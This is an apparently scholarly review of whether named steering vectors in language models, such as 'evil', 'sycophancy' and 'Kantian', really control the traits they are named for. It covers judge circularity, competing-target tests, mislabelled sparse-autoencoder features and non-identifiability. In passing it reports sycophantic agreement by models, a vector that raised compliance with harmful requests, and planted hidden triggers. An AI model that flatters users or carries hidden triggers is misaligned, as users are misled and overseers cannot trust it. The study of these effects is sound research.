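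When the same description guides both the filter and the final scoring, an error in how the judge scores evil affects both steps and goes unnoticed. Suppose a judge gives cruel answers 90, gloomy answers 60 and ordinary answers 10 (the numbers are invented). A filter that keeps answers scoring above 50 will keep both the cruel and the gloomy ones. If most of those are gloomy, the vector will point largely toward gloom. Steering with it will produce gloomy text, which the judge will score at 60. The researchers will then report that evil rose from 10 to 60, even though the model may have written nothing cruel.

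In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), researchers steered a small Gemma model toward evil and used a larger Gemma model to judge whether each output was evil. At first the measured evil rose because the judge counted text as evil when it was only weakly related, such as text containing "cold" or "sad". The researchers rewrote the judge's prompt, and doubted that replacing its yes-or-no verdicts with finer scores would be enough to fix the problem.

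Using several models doesn't remove the problem. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote the contrasting prompts, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered them and GPT-4.1-mini rated the answers. That protects against the quirks of any one model, but the prompts and the ratings were still based on the same trait.

Still, calling the test circular is an exaggeration, because it can fail, and it nearly did for humour. Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered without the descriptions of Alex's character and scored the results on 20 questions that they hadn't used to build the direction. But the test can't show whether the standard used for scoring is right, just as an exam marked with a faulty answer key shows only whether pupils have learned the key.

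Zeng and colleagues asked a psychologist who hadn't seen their results which of 17 ways a clinician might behave were desirable, and the psychologist chose seven. According to the judge, both models strongly showed the same six traits without steering, and all six were among those seven. So the judge's scores weren't arbitrary. But the check covered only unsteered answers, and a judge that gave high marks to anything that sounded professional would also have passed.

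### Implications that nobody tested

*PERSONA* uses the trait name "consistent" in a sense far from its ordinary meaning. The positive instruction is to prefer traditional and established methods and avoid experimental ideas, and the negative one is to seek novelty. The questions include how a company should update its business strategy. The name probably comes from the Big Five, where psychologists often describe people low in openness as "consistent".

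The resulting vector might control conventional advice very well. But a business that turned up its chatbot's consistency would expect customers who ask the same question to get the same answer, and these instructions have nothing to do with that.

"Evil" also implies more than a score for a single answer can measure. We expect an evil person to want harm, and perhaps to hide this and try again later. Lin makes a similar point about anxiety. A model may agree that it worries about the future, but anxiety in people presupposes an experience of time, a lasting self and a body that can be harmed, and nobody has established that language models have these. Lin recommends developing computational versions of psychological concepts, which keep each concept's role in a theory but allow for a different mechanism.

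To address this complaint, researchers have to work out what the word implies and test each implication, or choose a narrower name, rather than write better prompts. "Prefers conventional advice" would be a less interesting label than "consistent", but *PERSONA*'s instructions would support it.

### Ways out of the circle

Researchers can check whether a label fits a direction by testing the direction on something that its prompts never mentioned. A sycophancy direction, for instance, should make a model abandon a correct sum when the user objects. Researchers could score this with an answer key, so no judge would need to know what sycophancy is. Tests like this can also provide evidence against a label. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier finding that a "happiness" vector could make a model comply with harmful requests. Happiness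 isn't usually associated with this behavior, so the vector probably contained something else, perhaps a general willingness to go along with the user.

Researchers can also find the directions first and name them afterwards. Hiramatsu and colleagues did this by breaking steering vectors into components. They paired activations from one set of answers with the most similar activations from another, subtracted, and trained a small sparse autoencoder on the differences, which gave them a number of unnamed directions. They then steered a model with each direction, showed a judge the steered and unsteered answers to the same general instructions, and asked the judge to guess what concept the direction represented.

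They then steered the model on new instructions and had a judge score, from 0 to 2, how well each answer fitted the guess. They kept only directions that averaged above 1. A guess could therefore fail, unlike a name that researchers choose at the outset. When they broke down a vector built from unsafe answers minus safe ones, some components concerned refusing requests, and removing these changed the model's behaviour. A researcher who had trusted the name "unsafe" would have had little reason to look for refusals there.

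One weakness of the method is that the judge scoring the new answers is given the guess, which brings back a little of the original problem. Another is that the method drops directions whose names fail, so the remaining ones can't be used to estimate how many of all the directions tested have a clear meaning.

A third approach is not to tell the judge the target. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, built difference-of-means vectors for 334 concepts and trained vectors another way for 119 persona behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol read eight texts from a model steered with one of the vectors and chose the matching description from a list of ten, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. The judge was right about 86% of the time for the concepts and 87% for the behaviours, compared with 99% when it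 read genuine examples.

Most of these names describe what the vectors do well enough for a stranger to recognise it, though the judge failed to pick the right description about one time in seven. But the difficulty of the test depends on the other nine descriptions. Evil is easy to tell from a love of cooking but much harder to tell from despair, so the gloomy answers in the invented example above would pass as evil if the other descriptions were all like a love of cooking. Even a perfect score would identify only the vector's effect, since *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* argues that infinitely many different vectors can have the same effect.

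De Schamphelaere and colleagues also trained a language model to read directions without steering. Given a direction, it writes a passage meant to produce activations that point the same way in the model under study. Its training reward is the cosine similarity between the direction and those activations, so it needs no trait words, and anyone can check a passage by running it through the model. The judge identified 96% of the concepts and 84% of the persona behaviours from these passages. However, the method misses some kinds of content. When the researchers planted hidden triggers in a model, the trigger appeared in 69% of the passages if it was an ordinary theme such as Norway, but in none if it was a three-digit code.

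### How models define their own vectors

Another option is to ask the model what a vector means. This works badly during steering, because steering strong enough to have an effect tends to garble the reply. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) uses a less direct method, in which researchers invent a word and train only the numbers that represent it until the word produces a certain kind of answer. They then use a 12-question survey to ask the model what the word means.

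In an informal experiment posted online, researchers applied this method to trait directions in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They built directions for evil, sycophancy and hallucination in the usual way. When they steered the model with the evil direction, a judge gave its answers an average evil score of about 93 out of 100. They then trained one new word on answers from a model told to be evil, and another on answers from a model steered with the evil direction.

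The model defined the first word as roughly "evil" and the second as masochistic existential dread, with evil as a secondary theme. It defined the equivalent word for sycophancy as something like warmth, and the one for hallucination as something like mysticism.

These definitions would be weak evidence on their own, since Contreras found that models' descriptions of themselves hardly match their behaviour. But the researchers also tested them without relying on the model's self-descriptions. When they told the model to be dreadful but not evil, its answers lay about as far along the evil direction as those written under steering, yet the judge gave them an evil score of only about 19. Answers meant to be warm but not sycophantic also lay far along the sycophancy direction, and their sycophancy score was 55, compared with 89 under steering. For hallucination, the score didn't fall much.

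If a company used the evil direction as an alarm, gloomy poetry might therefore set it off. De Schamphelaere and colleagues found a different kind of failure, because they tested what a vector makes a model write. A direction could reliably make a model write evil text and still be poor at detecting such text.

The evil direction probably mixes evil and dread. The experiment doesn't show that it is a dread direction, because it used one fairly small model, and the instruction to be dreadful was much more detailed than the original instructions to be evil, which may have moved its answers further along the direction. An equally detailed instruction to be evil but not dreadful also produced answers far along the direction, though slightly less far. Answers written with the "dread" word scored about 80 for evil, so this model seems to turn dread into evil unless told not to.

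### When a label fits the texts but not the effect

Sparse autoencoder features usually get their labels from the passages that activate them most, so a label describes what activates the feature. Researchers have to test separately what happens when they strengthen it.

Sometimes a label doesn't even describe the activating passages correctly. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined features in Llama 3.1 8B that a language model had labelled automatically. The label "mentions of coffee and related terms" fit its feature, which responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. Strengthening that feature changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. But a feature in a later layer, labelled "references to coffee", also responded to "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and had the model finish a sentence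 about people lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote "casket". Both the feature's activity and its effect suggested that it represented the letters "coff". A "Morocco" feature also responded to "morsel" and "morals".

Ronge and colleagues also found abstract features that matched their labels, including one for regret and mourning that made the model's stories sad. They chose their examples by hand, so their results show that labels can be wrong but not how often.

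In other cases the label fits the texts that activate a feature but not the effect of strengthening it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that they had labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active when the model said things like "I don't have personal thoughts". Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. If the label described the feature's effect, strengthening the feature should have kept this figure high, but it fell to 34% at a medium steering strength and to zero at a high one. At the medium strength, the model often answered in the style of a philosopher, discussing the nature of thought.

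Some of this was damage, since only 12 of the 96 answers at the medium dose were free of repeated phrases and reasonably varied in vocabulary. The researchers consider a feature in Gemma-2-2B a cleaner case. When they suppressed it, the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 97% to 61%, and the model began calling itself "we" in every answer, while the text stayed fluent. Only the "we" was surprising, since suppressing a disclaimer feature would be expected to reduce disclaimers.

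They also had separate copies of Claude Opus 4.7 label the Qwen feature without telling them where the samples came from. Two copies read the texts that activated the feature most, and both described introspective reflection without mentioning disclaimers. Two others read steered answers, and both called the feature "introspective philosophical contemplation framing applied indiscriminately to any topic". The feature's label therefore depended on which texts the labeller saw. A search through the 50 top-ranked features in Qwen found no other clear mismatch of this kind, but Qwen's text was already breaking down at the doses that changed its style. The researchers don't estimate how common such mismatches are.

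*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can do this kind of research, gives another example. Several agents looked for a feature that represents Portuguese. Three found one that made a model answer in fluent Portuguese. Four others submitted features whose activity correlated with Portuguese text, but strengthening them had no effect on any of six test prompts.

A feature can also have a real effect that is hard to name because it changes with the context. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed individual features from Gemma-2-2B, each in many contexts, and recorded how its next-word predictions changed. Few features had a consistent effect. Features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, were more consistent than features that help with an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in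 the text. This makes sense for copying, since the next word depends on what the model is copying.

Sycophancy may be more like copying than like a fact about Paris. A sycophantic model says whatever the user already thinks, so strengthening sycophancy should favour different words with different users. An inconsistent effect on words is therefore not a reason to reject the label if the model keeps siding with the user.

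Researchers usually test a trait direction by adding it to the model's activations and seeing what happens. They less often check which ordinary texts lie far along it. To test the label "evil", they could take a large, varied sample of texts that weren't selected for evil, find the ones furthest along the direction, and ask readers who don't know the label to describe them. If the readers keep answering "gloomy", the label should change, even if adding the direction has the expected effect.

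## Whether a direction controls the named trait or its neighbours

A direction labelled "evil" that mostly tracks gloom can still make a model write evil text, and a researcher who scores only evil will miss the gloom. When steering raises a model's sycophancy score, researchers usually compare that score with the unsteered model's and with the score after adding a random vector of the same length. Neither comparison can show whether the vector acts through sycophancy or through something close to it.

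Suppose that a "sycophancy" vector consists almost entirely of warmth, and that warm answers tend to agree with the user. Steering with this vector will raise the sycophancy score, while a random vector will hardly change it. The sycophancy vector passes both comparisons because neither the unsteered model nor the random vector has the added warmth. To find out whether it affects sycophancy other than through warmth, you need to compare it with a vector that adds only warmth.

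Philosophers call an intervention fat-handed if it violates Woodward's requirement by changing both its target and something else that affects the outcome. A vector built from two instructions that differ in several ways is probably fat-handed.

### The competing-target test

Xu and Sun propose a competing-target test, which compares a vector with one built in the same way for a rival target. They tried it on Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and act utilitarianism, which judges an act by the welfare it produces. A Kantian and a utilitarian may both refuse to deceive a friend, the Kantian because deception treats the friend merely as a means, and the utilitarian because the lie would reduce total welfare. A vector that really controls one theory should therefore change the reasons in an answer, even if the decision stays the same.

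The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. They gave each model 64 moral dilemmas, once with a neutral instruction to decide and explain, and once with an instruction that defined either Kantian or utilitarian ethics. They derived a vector for each theory from the differences in activations at layer 20, then steered the models with each vector on eight new dilemmas.

A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored every answer for both theories. For each theory it gave 0 to 2 points for using the theory's standard, 0 to 2 for applying it to the situation, and 0 to 2 for using it to support the conclusion. Dividing the total by six gives a score from 0 to 1. The specificity of the Kantian vector is then

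Spec(K) = Y_K(v_K) − Y_K(v_U),

where Y_K(v) is the Kantian score of answers steered with the vector v. The utilitarian vector's specificity uses the utilitarian score in the same way. For example, suppose that unsteered answers have a Kantian score of 0.50, the Kantian vector raises this to 0.70, and the utilitarian vector raises it to 0.66. The Kantian vector has gained 0.20 over the unsteered model, but its specificity is only 0.04, because the utilitarian vector does nearly as well at producing Kantian answers.

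Xu and Sun average the specificities of the two vectors. If the Kantian vector had a stronger effect in general, one specificity would be too high and the other too low, so averaging them would cancel most of the error.

A low average could also mean that the study was too small to detect a difference. The researchers therefore used an equivalence test, with 1/12 (half a point on one of the three criteria) as the smallest difference that would matter. They called two vectors interchangeable only if the average specificity was below 1/12 even at the upper end of its plausible range, a one-sided 95% bound.

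The low average could also occur if the judge can't tell the theories apart. To rule this out, the researchers told the models in plain words to reason as a Kantian or as a utilitarian. Each instruction raised the score for its own theory and lowered the score for the other. The resulting gap between the two scores averaged 0.74 to 0.98, depending on the model and the wording.

The vectors produced almost no gap. In the main experiment, the upper limits were at most 0.05 in Llama, 0.03 in OLMo and 0.02 in Qwen. At the lower dose, the two vectors produced word-for-word identical answers in 19% to 59% of cases. This evidence doesn't depend on a judge. In a dilemma about a teacher who suspects a student of cheating, OLMo's unsteered answer scored 0.83 for both theories. The Kantian instruction changed the scores to 1.00 and 0, but neither vector changed them.

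This result is weaker than it looks, because the doses were low. None of the vectors met the researchers' own standard for a useful effect on the new dilemmas, and most of the identical answers in Qwen were the same as the unsteered ones. Two vectors that do very little will be interchangeable whatever they represent. The follow-up experiment is more convincing because the researchers steered by the whole distance between the average activations, and by twice that distance. At the whole distance, average specificity was 0.02 to 0.03. At twice the distance, it reached 0.14 in OLMo, which is above the margin, but this was because both vectors lowered the utilitarian score and the Kantian one lowered it more. The quality of the text also fell too far. The other two models reached 0.05 and 0.06, which were too uncertain to place below the margin.

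Some vectors do pass the test. Xu and Sun built vectors for optimistic and pessimistic tones in the same way, and each moved answers toward the tone it was built for. At twice the distance, average specificity was 0.22 to 0.28 in all three models.

### What the two vectors share

To see why the ethical vectors failed and the tones passed, split each pair into a shared part s and a specific part d:

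s = (v_K + v_U)/2 and d = (v_K − v_U)/2, so that v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d.

Suppose the Kantian vector is (4, 1) and the utilitarian vector is (4, −1). Their average, s, is (4, 0), and half their difference, d, is (0, 1). The first coordinate might track a request to apply some ethical theory, and the second which theory to apply. The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 15/17, or about 0.88, and d contributes 1/17, or about 6%, of the Kantian vector's squared length.

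In general, if both vectors have length r and their cosine is c, the squared length of d is

(r² + r² − 2r²c)/4 = r²(1 − c)/2,

so the specific part holds (1 − c)/2 of the total. The ethical vectors had cosines of 0.85 to 0.90, which leaves 5% to 8% for the difference between Kant and the utilitarians. The tone vectors had cosines of 0.2 to 0.5, which leaves 25% to 40%.

In every model, the shared part pointed more toward the vector for a generic instruction to apply some unnamed ethical framework than toward the vector for an irrelevant paragraph of the same length. It also resembled what an economic and a legal perspective have in common (cosine about 0.7), so it may represent a request to reason from a given point of view. Steering with the shared part alone moved answers toward the Kantian side in all three models, but the shift was clearly larger than with a random vector only in OLMo.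 A vector labelled "utilitarian" can therefore make answers more Kantian, because it contains this shared part.

Discarding s and steering with d alone, at its natural size, opened only about a tenth of the gap that the instructions did, no more than a random vector the size of the framework vectors. Scaling d up opened a quarter to four tenths of that gap before the quality of the answers fell too far.

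### What follows for trait words

Plain instructions separated Kant's theory from utilitarianism almost perfectly, so the vectors' failure doesn't show that the models confuse the two. The researchers also replaced the activations at the last token of the prompt, at every layer, with those from a prompt that defined one of the theories. This produced a gap at most 2% as large as the one the instructions produced. The model seems to draw on the instruction's own tokens as it writes, and a vector taken from the last token can't replace them. So if the vectors for two trait words are interchangeable, that is a reason to distrust the vectors, but not yet to treat the words as naming one trait.

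Ordinary trait directions may also do better than this result suggests. Xu and Sun subtracted a neutral instruction, whereas the usual method subtracts an instruction to show the opposite trait. Both instructions in the usual method ask for a particular manner, so the effect of being asked for one should mostly cancel. But neighbouring traits would remain, because an instruction to flatter differs from an instruction to disagree in warmth and tact as well as in agreement.

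Xu and Sun list several limits. They tested only two theories, in three fairly small models, mostly at one layer and only by adding vectors. Llama had one borderline exception at a later layer. The main test had eight dilemmas, though 24 more gave the same result for the mean-difference vectors. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, reached the same overall verdicts, but its Kantian scores correlated with the first judge's at only .22 to .34. The scores also measure the reasons stated in an answer, which may not be the reasons that produced it.

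### How much trait vectors overlap

The same calculation gives the cosine between any two trait vectors. *PERSONA* built ten vectors, one for each end of the Big Five traits, and describes them as approximately orthogonal (close to right angles), although vectors for opposite ends of a trait point in nearly opposite directions. It tested independence by steering with one pair, holding the "outgoing" vector at a fixed dose while varying the "compassionate" one. Agreeableness rose from 85 to 98 out of 100, while extraversion rose only from 84 to 86. This is good discriminant evidence for that pair, but a stronger test would have used the "nervous" and "careless" vectors, which overlap.

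Steering also has side effects that Big Five scores don't measure. Harmful prompts from a standard test succeeded on Qwen2.5-7B 25.3% of the time without steering, 29.8% with steering toward "inventive", and 20.5% with steering toward "consistent". These changes are modest, but the trait words give no reason to expect them.

Measured overlap also depends on the method. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, report that Big Five directions built from differences of means share a low-dimensional subspace. Any five vectors fit in five dimensions, so this is evidence of overlap only if clearly fewer are enough. Frising and Balcells found little overlap between directions for different traits when they used regression. A second method, which looks for the directions of greatest variation, gave directions almost at right angles to the regression ones. A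 low cosine between two directions may therefore reflect the method as much as the traits.

We should expect some overlap between trait vectors, because people's scores on Big Five questionnaires are correlated. In *ActTraitBench* (2026), extraversion correlated with neuroticism at −.44 and with conscientiousness at .39. If a model learned about personality from human writing, vectors at right angles would be a little suspicious. A trait's vector should overlap with its neighbours' vectors about as much as the traits themselves correlate.

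### The 53-trait audit and pairs of traits

Zeng and colleagues ran the widest survey of trait vectors so far, covering 19 general traits, 17 of clinicians, 8 of primary-school teachers and 9 of AI agents. They called a trait natural if the unsteered model scored at least 70 out of 100 and steering added no more than 10 points, and steerable if the model started below 70 and steering added at least 10. Qwen3-8B had 28 steerable traits and 24 natural ones, while gpt-oss-20b had 18 steerable and 29 natural. The boundaries are rough, since raising or lowering the required gain changed the label of up to ten traits per model.

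They also steered Qwen3-8B with two of the general traits at once, for all 171 pairs, with both vectors at the highest dose. Then they compared each trait's score with its score when that trait was steered alone.

| Outcome | Meaning | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive | Both traits score at least 50 and neither loses more than 20 points | 64 |
| Dominant | One trait scores at least 50 and the other loses more than 20 points | 67 |
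| Destructive | Both traits lose more than 20 points | 40 |

All 40 destructive pairs combined two steerable traits, and they made up a third of the 120 pairs of that kind. Of the 48 pairs that combined a steerable trait with a natural one, 26 were constructive and 22 were dominant.

This result doesn't establish which traits conflict inside the model, because two vectors at full strength push the activations further than one, and too large a push can spoil any answer. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no specificity controls, such as random vectors of the same size. Natural traits are also likely to survive combined steering because the model shows them without steering. The comparison also can't show whether steering sycophancy alone makes a model more agreeable, which we would need to know to judge whether the label is right.

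### Splitting a vector into parts

In practice, the competing-target test can only check for competitors that someone has already thought of, so it can miss anything in a vector that nobody suspected. The splitting method of Hiramatsu and colleagues could help here, because it breaks a vector into unnamed directions, which are named only afterwards.

In one test, a vector made from answers to medical research questions minus answers to general ones was split into parts. In Qwen2.5-7B, at the later of the two layers tested, four parts remained after a filter removed inconsistent ones. One brought in the vocabulary of cell signalling, one treatments and procedures, one the framing of research findings, and one diseases and their complications. When the whole vector was used to steer the model on 128 instructions, a judge named a wide range of effects, from immune signalling to the fuel that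 cars burn in heavy traffic. The effects of each part were more alike, with an average similarity between the judge's descriptions of 0.33, compared with 0.21 for the whole vector. Some of this improvement came from the filter.

A medical topic is much broader than a trait, so a sycophancy vector might not separate into parts as neatly. But if one of its parts were warmth or formality, researchers would know which competing vector to build.

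### Vectors that reduce sycophancy without being built for it

Two vectors with a high cosine must have similar effects, at least at small doses, but two vectors at nearly right angles can also change the same behaviour. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) report a clear example in *Playing Devil's Advocate*. They used vectors for the roles of Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate from Lu and colleagues' library, none of which had been built with sycophancy in mind.

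The researchers compared the three role vectors with a sycophancy vector built from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. In the test, a user states a philosophical opinion and the model chooses between two answers, one of which agrees. Without steering, Gemma 2 27B chose the agreeing answer 59.7% of the time and Qwen 3 32B chose it 84% of the time. To measure the effect of steering, the researchers subtracted the log-probability of the other answer from that of the agreeing one. On average, steering with the role vectors lowered this difference by 68% as much as the sycophancy vector did in Gemma, and by 98% as much in Qwen. Yet the cosine similarity between each role vector and the sycophancy vector was below 0.17 in absolute value.

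The Skeptic vector would have passed the usual steering test if someone had labelled it "honesty" or "anti-sycophancy". The test shows that a vector lowers agreement, and there seem to be many ways to do that. In Qwen, random vectors lowered the measure by 0.76 on average, with wide variation, compared with 1.70 to 2.27 for the roles. Random vectors had much less effect in Gemma. Despite Qwen's average of 98%, the vectors also differed in their effect on actual choices. The Judge vector reduced agreement by only 4.4 percentage points, compared with 20.9 for the purpose-built vector.

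The names of the roles were a poor guide to their effects. Agreeable roles such as Peacekeeper and Collaborator did not reliably make the models more sycophantic. Steering toward the Contrarian vector reduced sycophancy in Gemma, while steering away from it did so in Qwen. In Qwen, the Assistant Axis lowered the sycophancy measure by 2.41, more than the purpose-built sycophancy vector did (1.97). This adds to the suspicion that, at least in Qwen, a broad variable accounts for some of what researchers attribute to sycophancy directions.

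Kelkar and colleagues checked for one unwanted neighbour, a habit of disagreeing with everything. They gave Qwen eight true claims and eight false ones, and it gave the correct fact for all 16 under the Skeptic and Judge vectors, as it did without steering. This helps distinguish the vectors' effects from general disagreement, but the sample is small and the AI model that graded the answers was not blinded to which vector had produced each one. The researchers also used sycophancy questions to choose the doses, so the vectors weren't entirely independent of sycophancy.

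### A test of sycophancy against politeness

Politeness would be a good competing trait to test against sycophancy, because researchers' instructions often vary both. The anti-sycophantic instruction in *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) tells the model to be accurate, but also not to soften its corrections to please people. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) contrasts characters such as a flatterer and a people-pleaser with others such as a blunt advisor, who gives direct feedback even when it is socially uncomfortable.

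Researchers would build a sycophancy vector and a politeness vector with the same method, then steer a model with each while users make false claims. They could score sycophancy by using an answer key to find the share of false claims the model accepts. This covers only one kind of sycophancy, so excessive praise would need its own test. Readers would rate the politeness of every answer.

Sycophancy and politeness can occur together, as Kantian and utilitarian reasoning mostly can't, so the positive control has to change. Researchers could give the model four instructions, which are to agree politely, agree curtly, correct politely and correct curtly. If the two scores don't move separately under these instructions, the readers are probably marking disagreement as rude, and the test can't go ahead. With invented numbers, the steering results might look like this:

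| Steering | False claims accepted | Politeness (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 60 |
| Sycophancy vector | 60% | 80 |
| Politeness vector | 25% | 85 |

The sycophancy vector's specificity is 60 − 25 = 35 points, so it controls agreement in a way that politeness doesn't explain. The politeness vector's specificity is only 85 − 80 = 5 points, because the sycophancy vector makes answers almost as polite. Researchers should report both scores, not only their average of 20, because a developer who subtracts the sycophancy vector should expect the model to become ruder as well as less sycophantic. They should also repeat the comparison at several doses, in case one vector is stronger, and make sure that the doses are high enough to change the answers.

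If the politeness vector instead raised acceptance of false claims to 55%, the two vectors would have nearly the same effect on how often the model agrees. Researchers would then have little reason to call the first one "sycophancy". They could try to build a better vector from the four instructions by subtracting polite corrections from polite agreement, so that the tone stays the same and only the agreement changes.

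## Whether independent methods arrive at the same direction

A sycophancy vector that outperforms a politeness vector could still largely reflect the instructions researchers wrote for it. They can check by looking for sycophancy with another method and seeing whether they find the same direction. Campbell and Fiske called for methods that really differ, but with language models it is easy to pick methods that look different and share the same sources of error.

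### When agreement counts as evidence

A second newspaper's report that a minister has resigned adds a lot of evidence if the two papers had separate sources, but almost none if both copied the same agency story.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a method always finds a convincing sycophancy direction when the label is right, and does so half the time when the label is wrong. If the label starts with a 50% chance of being right, one success raises that chance to 67%. Success with a second method that makes its mistakes independently raises it to 80%. But if the second method repeats the first one's mistakes 95% of the time, its success raises the chance to only 68%.

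A difference of means, a principal component and a probe are barely independent when researchers compute all three from the same answers. If the sycophantic answers are also warmer, the average difference will include warmth, the main axis of the differences probably will too, and the probe will use warmth if that helps it classify the answers. Agreement among the three shows that the result doesn't depend much on the calculation, but it doesn't show that the direction represents sycophancy alone.

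These methods can also disagree when both are correct. Suppose the first entry of an activation is sycophancy plus some background noise, and the second entry is the noise alone. Sycophancy changes only the first entry, so the difference of means points along (1, 0). The best probe subtracts the noise, so its weights are (1, −1). The cosine similarity between the two directions is only 0.71, although (1, 0) correctly describes how sycophancy changes the activation and (1, −1) is the right way to detect it. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, draw the same distinction for sparse autoencoders, which have one part that detects features and another that rebuilds activations from them. This may partly explain why Frising and Balcells got nearly unrelated directions from two methods.

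The table ranks some possible second methods, from least to most independent of the usual recipe.

| Second method | What it still shares with the usual recipe |
|---|---|
| A probe or principal component from the same answers | The prompts, the answers and the judge |
| New instructions or characters for the same trait | The description of the trait, and a model acting on request |
| Answers to ordinary questions, sorted with an answer key | The researchers' idea of what counts as sycophancy |
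| A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text | The model, and a reader who knows the trait words |
| Ratings of behaviour by people who know nothing about directions | Only the ordinary meaning of the word |

Separately fine-tuned copies of one model would come fairly high in this table, among the less independent methods, because they share most of their original weights.

### An invented multitrait-multimethod table

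Campbell and Fiske's matrix shows why the ranking matters. Suppose researchers score 300 answers for both sycophancy and politeness in three ways: by position along a difference-of-means direction, by a probe trained on the examples used to compute that direction, and by human ratings. The figures below are correlations across the answers, invented for illustration.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
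| 1. Sycophancy, difference of means | | | | | |
| 2. Politeness, difference of means | .70 | | | | |
| 3. Sycophancy, probe | .95 | .68 | | | |
| 4. Politeness, probe | .67 | .94 | .72 | | |
| 5. Sycophancy, people | .35 | .30 | .34 | .29 | |
| 6. Politeness, people | .33 | .55 | .31 | .54 | .20 |

The sycophancy direction correlates with people's ratings of sycophancy at only .35. It predicts their ratings of politeness almost as well (.33), so there is hardly any reason to call it a sycophancy direction. The first four rows alone look more encouraging, because the two sycophancy measures correlate at .95 and the two politeness measures at .94.

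The politeness direction does better, with .55 for politeness and .30 for sycophancy. People see the two traits as fairly separate in these answers (.20), but the two directions correlate at .70, so most of the directions' overlap comes from the method. Researchers have published many correlations between directions, but a complete table of this kind for trait directions would also need the last two rows, which are the expensive ones.

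### Why different directions can have the same effect

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (February 2026) claims that even a perfect steering result would be consistent with many directions. A small example is enough to prove the main point.

Suppose an activation has two entries and the rest of the model uses only the first. The readout is then (1, 0), which means that the model multiplies the first entry by 1 and the second by 0 and adds the results. Steering the activation (3, 2) with the vector (1, 0) gives (4, 2), and steering it with (1, 5) gives (4, 7). The readout is 4 both times, so the model writes the same text. At any dose α the readout rises by

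α × (1 × 1 + 0 × 0) = α for (1, 0), and α × (1 × 1 + 0 × 5) = α for (1, 5).

No experiment that compares steered outputs could distinguish the two vectors, even though their cosine similarity is 1/√26, or about 0.20. The vector (1, 100) would also produce the same steered outputs, and its cosine similarity with (1, 0) is 0.01.

In a real model, the readout is a large table of numbers J, which records how much each possible next word's score changes when each entry of the activation changes a little. For small doses, steering with v changes the scores by about αJv. If some vector n has no effect, so that Jn = 0, then

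J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv.

Adding any multiple of n to v also leaves the effect unchanged, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect as v. The set of all such n is the null space of J.

The proof requires the null space to contain nonzero directions, which the size of J doesn't guarantee. A model with about 4,000 entries per activation and 50,000 possible next words could respond to every direction. The paper argues that in practice models respond appreciably to only a small fraction of them, which it estimates at 139 of 2,048 dimensions for Qwen2.5-3B and 57 of 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B. But the researchers didn't measure the null space directly, and a direction with a tiny effect is not quite the same as one with none. J also changes with the prompt, so a direction drops out altogether only if it has no effect on any prompt.

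The paper's second argument is that one could multiply all the activations at a layer by some matrix and rewrite the next layer to undo it. The model would behave exactly as before, but the sycophancy vector would contain different numbers. This is true, but it is only a change of units, like giving a city's position in miles instead of kilometres. The argument doesn't show that two vectors in the same unaltered model act alike, and the researchers accept that nobody can use it on a model whose weights stay fixed.

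### Did the vectors do anything?

The researchers also tested the idea on formality, politeness and humour. For each trait, they used 50 pairs of prompts, such as one asking for a professional email and one asking for a text to a friend, and took the difference of means at a middle layer of each model. They then added a random vector at right angles to the trait vector, steered with the altered vector, and compared the texts using a scoring program that counted things like formal and informal expressions.

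The scores hardly differed. The average Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores) was about 0.1 in both models, below the 0.2 limit the researchers had set for a negligible effect.

But, as with Xu and Sun's vectors at low doses, the scores would also match if neither vector did much. To rule this out, we need to know how far the trait vector moved the scores from their unsteered values. Steering with the random right-angle vector alone was 96% to 101% as effective as steering with the trait vector, which suggests that the trait vector didn't move the scores far. The researchers present this result as further support for their claim.

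If a random vector gets the same politeness score as the politeness vector, that looks more like evidence against the experiment than evidence that a working politeness vector has many equivalents. In the two-number example, steering with only the idle part, (0, 5), does nothing. The scores probably match because either neither vector changed politeness much or any push of that size changes it.

The way the researchers built the altered vectors is also puzzling. According to the paper, they chose the size of the added part so that the new vector would be about as long as the old one. Adding a part at right angles always makes a vector longer, so, taken literally, the added part must have been tiny. It would then be unsurprising that the old and new vectors gave similar results.

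A further test compared the scores the models gave to possible next words, using an added vector as long as the trait vector. The researchers divided the change caused by the added vector by the gap between steering with the trait vector and steering with a random one. The ratio was between 0.49 and 0.90, and they took a ratio below 1 as a sign of equivalence. But if the trait vector has length 1, the added vector also moves the activation by 1. A random vector of the same length is almost at right angles to the trait vector, so the two are about √2 apart. We would therefore expect a ratio of about 1/√2, or 0.71, from a model that responded equally to every direction. Llama's ratios were a little lower than that (0.49 to 0.65), which is weak support for the claim, and Qwen's were higher (0.75 to 0.90).

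The researchers also built and tested vectors in four settings, including medical and legal topics and tweets. Across 24 combinations of model, trait and setting, d ranged from 0.21 to 0.63. They describe these effects as mostly small, which is fair, but every one exceeded their own limit for equivalence.

The mathematical point still holds, and Kelkar and colleagues provide better evidence for a weaker version of it. Their Skeptic and Judge vectors clearly reduced sycophancy, although they were nearly at right angles to the sycophancy vector.

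### What ordinary activity adds

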